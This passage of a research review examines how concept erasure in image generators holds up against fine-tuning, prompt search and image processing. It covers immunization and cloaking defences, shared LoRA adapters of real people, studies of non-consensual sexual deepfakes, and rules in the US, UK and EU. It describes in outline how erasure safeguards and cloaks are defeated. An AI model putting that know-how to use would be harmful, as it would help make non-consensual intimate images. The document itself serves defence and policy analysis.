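| ESD-u | 6 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 35 / 26 | 15 / 4 |
| ESD, all layers, strong | 6 / 0 | 32 / 2 | 56 / 33 | 15 / 6 |
| SDD | 1 / 0 | 33 / 20 | 54 / 49 | 18 / 8 |
| UCE | 17 / 1 | 37 / 25 | 37 / 25 | 27 / 4 |
| RECE | 5 / 4 | 16 / 7 | 23 / 13 | 8 / 6 |

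Meta-Unlearning slows deliberate relearning but doesn't stop it. With strong ESD, the share of flagged pictures rose from 2 percent after 50 steps to 33 percent after 300. After 300 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the share was only 4 to 8 percent, so the method looks more useful against accidental resurgence.

The damage to harmless concepts is visible but partly temporary. After one step of training on explicit pictures, a UCE model with Meta-Unlearning generated a picture with no human features for the prompt "woman". Over the next 11 steps, women reappeared in its pictures, but the quality was poor.

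The defence modestly reduces image quality before any fine-tuning, raising FID from 16.0 to 17.0 with ESD-u and from 17.6 to 19.2 with UCE. Gao, Pang and colleagues' evidence that legitimate fine-tuning still works is mainly sample pictures from SD-XL, which looked unaffected after 100 steps on harmless data. Aladawi and colleagues object that the mechanism can't distinguish malicious training from legitimate training. The difficult cases would be those in between, such as an art school that fine-tunes a model on life drawings, and the sample pictures don't cover them.

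### IMMA and its simulated user

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, had already used a simulated user to "immunize" a model, meaning to prepare its weights so that unwanted fine-tuning goes badly. They state the aim as two nested problems:

$$\max_\theta\; L(x_2;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; L(x_1;\, \theta, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights the developer releases, and $\phi$ is whatever the user trains, such as the two matrices of a LoRA adapter. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pictures of the unwanted concept, sampled separately. The inner problem is the user's training. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights to release that leave the trained adapter with a high loss.

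Fully training the simulated adapter in every round would take too long, so IMMA trains it for one step, changes the model's cross-attention weights to raise the adapter's loss, and continues with the same adapter in the next round. When Zheng and Yeh raised the loss without simulating a user's fine-tuning, they also ruined the model for other subjects.

The IMMA paper tested the method on ten objects, each erased by ESD from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. After only three passes of LoRA training over 20 pictures, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5 percent of pictures without IMMA and 2.2 percent with it. But IMMA also lowered recognition of the other nine objects from 70.6 to 49.3 percent before any fine-tuning, which is a large loss for a general-purpose model.

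Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop the model from learning ten new subjects. Immunizing the model with IMMA reduced the similarity between generated and reference pictures, as measured by DINO, by 37 percent for Textual Inversion and 28 percent for DreamBooth with LoRA, but by only 12 percent for ordinary DreamBooth. For a chair and a lighthouse, DreamBooth did better with IMMA than without. Ordinary DreamBooth can change the weights that IMMA prepared, which may explain the weaker effect.

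In every case, results degraded less for other subjects than for the protected one. This comparison is relative, so it doesn't show that legitimate users got results as good as before. *GIFT* (2025), which presents a later immunization method, states that existing defences either degrade the model or fail against users determined to fine-tune it.

### When later training differs from the simulation

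A developer can simulate only some of the ways people will train a model. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for IMMA and three later methods. Of the later methods, MIMA protects several concepts at once, and CLAMP is designed to last for thousands of training steps. The tests on image generators used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five artists' styles.

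The researchers changed one part of the later training at a time. Every kind of change weakened the protection from both IMMA and CLAMP. With MIMA, fine-tuned pictures were on average 20.8 percent less similar to the artist's work under the expected conditions. Under one altered condition, the average was −5.3 percent, meaning the immunized model learned the styles more easily than the untreated one. CLAMP kept much of its effect for some artists.

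The protection still weakened when the researchers immunized models against the variations they planned to test. So although IMMA's 2.2 percent is good evidence about the training that Zheng and Yeh simulated, it is weak evidence about what a downloaded model will resist.

### Erasure that withstands a search for the concept

Other methods try to erase the concept more thoroughly in the first place. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes their usual design, adversarial training, which alternates between searching for prompts that revive the concept and training against them, as STEREO does. According to Kim and Qi, AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, R.A.C.E. trains the U-Net, and Receler trains a set of added adapters. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, note that these methods often gain robustness but degrade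 other concepts.

Such training prepares a model for unusual prompts, but it may also help a little against changes to the model's weights. In Gao, Pang and colleagues' test, a model edited with RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on newly found text vectors, relearned nudity more slowly than models edited with the other plain methods. But Receler's nudity erasure broke down under ordinary fine-tuning in George and colleagues' experiment.

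Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, avoid the search for prompts. They take a picture that shows the concept and edit it so that the concept disappears but the rest stays the same. A Van Gogh landscape, for example, becomes a realistic view of the same scene. If $z'$ is the latent of the edited picture and $z_t$ the noisy latent of the original, the network has to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t z'}{b_t}$$

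This is the noise estimate that makes the clean picture come out as $z'$. The network learns it both with the caption and with an empty prompt, so the erasure doesn't depend on any word. Another loss term keeps the network's estimates for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues tried to recover an erased concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in seven tests. Six search for prompts or word vectors, and the seventh starts from a picture and uses no text. The table gives the percentage of successful recoveries in the hardest test for VisualErase, the results of the text-free test, and FID on ordinary prompts. The original model's FID was 14.0.

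| | VisualErase, hardest test | VisualErase, text-free test | STEREO, text-free test | VisualErase, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0 | 0 | 46 | 14.7 |
| Taylor Swift | 8 | 6 | 94 | 13.8 |
| Nudity | 0.1 | 0 | 47.5 | 15.5 |

Training with the empty prompt accounts for most of the improvement. When the model was trained with the caption alone, the text-free test recovered Van Gogh's style 66 percent of the time. Erasing the style took 14.2 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 30 minutes for STEREO.

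These are strong results, but none of the seven tests involves retraining the network, and Xiang and colleagues don't report how well the edited model learns new subjects. VisualErase changes responses that don't depend on the prompt, so there may be less left for fine-tuning to reconnect, but whether it resists fine-tuning still needs to be tested.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) confirms that most erasure research has centred on the first generation of Stable Diffusion. CeFlune, a method by Li, Liu and colleagues, also covers Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. It finds the layers that respond most to a concept and trains only those. However, its robustness tests also search for inputs without changing the model's weights.

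### Cloaking pictures before publication

Artists cannot control how a developer prepares a model, but they can alter the pictures it might learn from. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that adds a barely visible pattern, called a cloak, to an artwork before the artist posts it.

The cloak exploits the first part of the training step, in which an encoder compresses the picture. Two pictures that look the same to a person can give quite different encodings. For an artwork $x$, the tool looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the encoding $E(x + \delta)$ towards that of a different style. In outline, it solves

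$$\min_\delta\; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ too small to spoil the picture}$$

where $x_{\text{target}}$ represents the other style. Someone who fine-tunes on the cloaked works sees the artist's own style, but the network learns to connect the artist's name with something else.

Anti-DreamBooth, also from 2023, protects photographs of people and needs no target style. It searches for changes to the photographs such that a model trained on the altered versions with DreamBooth still has a high loss on the originals. This is similar to IMMA's nested problem, except that the defender changes the photographs instead of the model's weights.

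Shan and colleagues designed Glaze to protect artists from having models fine-tuned on their work, which can require as few as 20 pieces and take under 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. They measured success mostly by asking artists, since an automatic score can't settle whether a picture imitates someone's style. In surveys with more than 1,000 participants, 92 percent found the cloaks Glaze adds to images small enough not to reduce the value of the art, and 93 percent rated the protection as successful. The success rating was 87 percent when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the works used for training. The success rate stayed above 85 percent against attempts to defeat the cloak.

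Cloaking doesn't affect legitimate fine-tuning, because it doesn't change the model and artists can train on their own uncloaked originals. But Zheng and Yeh point out that it puts the work on artists, who have to cloak every picture before posting it.

Glaze's figures come from its developers and describe the models and countermeasures of 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well it protects images today. Zheng and Yeh found a reason for doubt in an early test of another cloaking tool, Mist, against Textual Inversion. Mist worked at first, and for seven of ten subjects most of the 30 participants judged the imitations made from uncloaked pictures to be better. But after the cloaked pictures went through routine image processing, the model learned the subject. Mist's developers had reported the same weakness.

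An artist can't update a cloak on copies that other people have already saved. The cloak on those copies has to withstand encoders and processing methods that didn't exist when the artist made it, and anyone who wants to imitate the style can wait for an encoder or method that defeats it.

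## Shared adapters, people's likenesses and the rules on them

People can use an adapter without training one. The files are small enough to download easily, and people share them in public libraries. Civitai and Hugging Face are two of the largest. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 221,304 model files on Civitai, of which 33,804, or 15 percent, targeted real people. Other files hold art styles or anime characters.

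An adapter needs a base model with matrices of the right shapes, so anyone who uses a popular base model can use the thousands of adapters made for it. Some developers now release models as starting points for fine-tuning. Krea did this in June 2026 with Krea 2 Raw, the undistilled version of Krea 2.

### Adapters for rare medical images

Many uses of adapters harm nobody, and some help where real pictures are scarce. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot a rare condition in chest X-rays, using only about 50 real examples of it. They trained a LoRA adapter for FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight model, on those 50 X-rays, giving each the same short caption, as in DreamBooth. They then generated about 1,000 artificial X-rays and added some of them to the classifier's training data.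 They did the same for cracks in industrial tiles, and tested both classifiers only on real pictures.

| | F1 | Recall | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, real pictures only | 0.193 | 0.130 | 0.846 |
| X-rays, four artificial per real one | 0.686 | 0.744 | 0.677 |
| Tiles, real pictures only | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Tiles, four artificial per real one | 0.296 | 0.423 | 0.313 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and F1 combines recall with the share of the cases it flags that are correct. On X-rays, the classifier's recall rose from 13 percent to 74 percent.

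PR-AUC measures how well the classifier ranks true cases above the rest, regardless of the cutoff for raising an alarm. It got worse on X-rays. The original classifier ranked the X-rays well but its cutoff was far too strict, so lowering the cutoff might have achieved much of the same gain. The tile result is better evidence that the classifier learned something from the artificial pictures, because its ranking improved too. Adding more artificial pictures didn't always help. With 20 per real picture, F1 fell back to 0.537 for X-rays and 0.235 for tiles.

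### Counting models of real people

The same procedure can train a model on 20 photographs of a person who never agreed to it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute made the first large count of such models in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They use "deepfake" to mean a realistic synthetic picture of an identifiable person.

Civitai's public records up to December 2024 list 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80 percent were also tagged as LoRA. A few people did much of the uploading. Of the 2,804 users who had published at least one such model, one had published 975. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 targeted women. Some of the people depicted weren't celebrities in the ordinary sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

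Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models on Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled about 2,080 as deepfake models. About 96 percent of these targeted women. On Civitai, 35 percent of the FLUX adapters they examined were of identifiable people, compared with 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion adapters. Only about 200 of the deepfake models in the sample were on Hugging Face.

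The researchers counted files and downloads but generated no pictures. A model of an actor can produce an ordinary portrait, so the 14.9 million downloads don't measure how many sexual images people made. The count also leaves out models that people share privately. The tags give some indication of intent. Uploaders had marked 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude". Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the "nude" tag.

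### What people share and make on forums

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied people who make sexual images of others without consent. They collected 282,154 comments from an anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments from a larger discussion site, all from June to November 2025. They read samples to develop a set of labels, then trained software to apply the labels to the rest of the message-board data. They looked only at text, not images.

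Guides that users reposted in every new thread on the message board led to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities, and to none of men. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for ways to make images independently, including adapters. Only 0.4 percent of requests to have images made received a response. Teaching seems to matter more than making images for others. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had earlier exchanged messages with someone who gave instructions. That doesn't show that the instruction caused them to start posting, and more than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so nobody can trace most users.

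Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of adapters and similar resources rise briefly in July and August, and suggest that some of the sharing had moved to the message board. In individual comments, users complained that they now had to make their own adapters, which supports this suggestion. The figures alone are weak evidence, though, because the data begin in June and include no baseline from before the removal.

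In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined the images themselves, downloading 49,874 pictures and videos from another part of the same message board over 41 days in early 2026. They counted 24,105 as synthetic sexual content. Automatic detectors identified 15,902 of these, all images. The other 8,203 were videos, which the researchers counted without checking each one because more than 98 percent of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. They estimated that 55.8 percent of the 24,105 items showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies.

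Some of that jump arises because earlier work included a site that allowed only celebrities. The software that separated celebrities from others was also right in only 88 of 100 test cases, but it would take a very large error to bring the share near 4.7 percent.

The shared fine-tuned models that Cui and colleagues found still overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. Ready-made adapters rarely exist for private people, and current editing models don't need them because they can alter a single photograph. Removing adapters of named people therefore protects celebrities more than it protects private people, such as a classmate or colleague.

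### The 2026 investigation of Hugging Face

In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics investigated editing models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Hugging Face's hosted demos, which let anyone run a model in a browser.

- **Checked for safeguards.** They collected the most-liked demos in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. It found a check on the output in 3 percent and a check on the user's request in none.
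- **Tested the models.** They gave the models behind nine leading image-editing demos one plain request to undress a person, using an AI-generated photograph. Seven complied.
- **Measured demand.** They put up editing demos of their own that recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual.

Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. The target was a minor in 6.7 percent of the sexual requests. Recognisable public figures accounted for 3.6 percent of requests, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that most targets are private people, although some of the photographs may have been AI-generated.

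Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their demos for sexual use. But the figure could be too high for the platform as a whole. Other services refuse sexual requests, so people who make them have more reason to try an unfamiliar demo, and a user who keeps getting an error may submit several versions of one request. The test of the models is less affected by this problem, since it doesn't depend on who visited the demos.

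In response to the findings, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

### Finding out what an adapter contains

Platforms rely mostly on the uploader's title, tags and sample pictures to find and remove adapters of real people, but an uploader who is breaking the rules can leave out the person's name. Qiu and colleagues developed a way to identify an adapter's main concept from its weights.

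The method uses the fact that a LoRA correction responds only to certain patterns in its input. The singular value decomposition gives the correction's input directions $v_j$ and their strengths $\sigma_j$, and the size of its response to an encoded word $h$ follows from them:

$$\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j \cdot h)^2$$

A word that the adapter was trained on should line up with the strongest directions. The search proceeds in four steps.

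1. Take the corrections whose input depends only on the text, which are those in the text encoder and in the cross-attention keys and values. Keep the two strongest input directions of each.
2. Score words and short phrases by how well they match both directions, using $(v_1 \cdot h)^2 (v_2 \cdot h)^2$ with $h$ scaled to length 1.
3. Combine high-scoring words into prompts, then repeatedly recombine and alter the best prompts for 100 rounds. The software generates no pictures up to this point, which keeps the search cheap.
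4. Generate five pictures for each prompt on the resulting shortlist, with and without the adapter. Choose the prompt whose pictures are consistent, resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts and differ from the base model's.

For example, suppose the two directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A word encoded as $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, while one encoded as $(1, 0)$ scores zero because it matches only one direction.

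A human reviewer then looks at the chosen prompt and its pictures. The prompt may differ from the original caption; for an adapter of Brad Pitt, the search returned a string of fragments that included "brad" and "pitt".

Qiu and colleagues assembled 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD-XL, 48 from public sites and 116 they trained themselves. They measured the distance between the pictures from each discovered prompt and reference pictures of the true concept as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable names, the average distance was 0.114. The best competing method without a hint about the concept scored 0.383, and one that had example pictures of the concept scored 0.183.

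They also tested whether the discovered prompt could confirm the right concept and reject a wrong one, counting any distance up to 0.3 as a match, and it was correct 98.0 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy because it uses only one wrong concept per adapter, while a moderator would have to choose among thousands of people. The measure also relies on CLIP, which Verma and colleagues avoided for faces because it can't reliably tell two people apart. The result is therefore better evidence that the method finds the right kind of thing than that it identifies the right person.

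An uploader with something to hide is more likely to train with a meaningless string than with a name. In pairs of adapters that differed only in this choice, the average distance rose from 0.129 with a name to 0.252 with a meaningless string, close to the cutoff. For invented people on SD-XL, the average was 0.358, beyond the cutoff. The method was more reliable when the researchers changed the training itself to hide the strongest directions. Only 4 percent of the adapters that still worked went undetected.

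The method is untested on diffusion transformers, many of which lack the text-only matrices it searches. It looks for one main concept, so it could miss others in the same adapter. Qiu and colleagues caution that finding nothing doesn't show that an adapter is harmless. No analysis of the weights can show whether the person in the pictures consented.

### Which rules reach which part

A rule can apply to the base model, the adapter, the site that hosts them or the finished image. Most of the older rules apply to the image.

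Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited showing those people in sexual or suggestive ways. Hawkins and colleagues point out a loophole in that rule, which let uploaders publish a model as long as its sample pictures were innocent. Civitai now removes models of real people, so its policy covers the adapter itself. The ban applies only on Civitai, and copies downloaded earlier still work.

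Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the policy also prohibits other content published without such consent, and it covers uploaded models. As written, it applies to adapters as fully as Civitai's rule does, but enforcement has been weak. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site that were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

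**United States.** The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, sites that publish users' content have had to let victims request removal. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Act covers people who share images and sites that host them, but not people who make the tools or teach others to use them. Publishing an adapter doesn't by itself fall under the Act, because an adapter isn't an image.

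**United Kingdom.** British law also dealt with images before the generators that make them. The Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, and Hawkins and colleagues report criticism that it did not cover creating them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating such an image of an adult without consent. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for child sexual abuse imagery. That wording would cover an adapter trained for the purpose, but probably not a general base model. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) also mentions British steps towards a ban on nudification apps, which alter photographs to make people appear undressed.

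**European Union.** A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing sexually explicit fakes of people. A broader ban under the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an "AI system" that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers can't place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

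The ban applies to "AI systems", and under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The ban therefore plausibly covers a hosted demo, which has an interface, but probably doesn't cover a base model or an adapter that someone merely offers for download as a file of weights. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, presents the investigation as showing that a ban on apps will miss tools upstream on Hugging Face. On this reading, that claim is correct for the files but probably not for the demos.

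Guidelines may settle the question. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

| | Base model | Adapter | Host | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's policy | No | Yes, if of a real person | Civitai only | Yes |
| Hugging Face's policy | Only if made for banned content | Yes, without consent | Hugging Face only | Yes |
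| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Sites that publish users' images | Yes, once shared |
| UK offences of creating and sharing | No | No | No | Yes |
| UK proposal of 2025 on abuse-image generators | Only if made or adapted for this | Yes, if made for this | Possibly, as a supplier | Already illegal |
| EU AI Act ban | Probably not as a file | Probably not as a file | Probably, for demos it runs | Covers generating it |

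### Should the base model's developer answer for later fine-tuning?

Few of these rules place any duty on the developer of a general-purpose base model that someone else later fine-tunes, and people disagree about whether they should.

The case for holding base model developers responsible starts with what they contribute. An adapter of a person mostly supplies a face, and the base model can already draw bodies, poses and rooms. The developer chose the training data and decided to publish the weights. The misuse is also foreseeable. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and that by December 44 percent of new FLUX adapters on Civitai were of identifiable people. Cui and colleagues found that most of the material they could trace came from open-weight models without safeguards, and they call for more robust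 safeguards in such models. There are also far fewer developers than uploaders, so a regulator could realistically supervise them.

The opposing argument is that the developer neither chooses the target nor sees the training. Fine-tuning on chest X-rays uses the same step as fine-tuning on a stranger's photographs, and nothing in the base model distinguishes them. Hawkins and colleagues, who want developers to do more, concede that fine-tuning is so effective that open-model developers will find it hard to prevent deepfakes completely. Current technical defences delay retraining at best. If developers were liable for every adapter, their safest course would be to stop publishing weights, which would also deprive the X-ray researchers of their base model. Krea's licence reflects this view by making whoever deploys the model responsible for filtering.

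Sharing makes the developer's position harder still. A defence that makes retraining slow and expensive deters someone who has to do it alone, but once one person has retrained the model and published the result, everyone else can download it. The defence then depends on hosts' willingness to remove such files, so a duty on developers would achieve little without one on hosts. Medeiros and colleagues argue similarly from their forum data, expecting measures against any single part of the chain to fall short. They want liability to extend to people who build tools and teach others, but warn against rules so broad that they cause harm themselves.

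Much of the disagreement depends on what "answer for" means. Hardly any evidence supports requiring a developer to guarantee that nobody can retrain its model, because no known method could ensure that. A narrower duty would cover whether the released model undresses people in images on a plain request, and whether the developer tested how easily a short, ordinary fine-tuning run restores what it had removed. A developer can measure both before release. Seven of the nine editing models in the Hugging Face investigation would have failed the first test without any fine-tuning.
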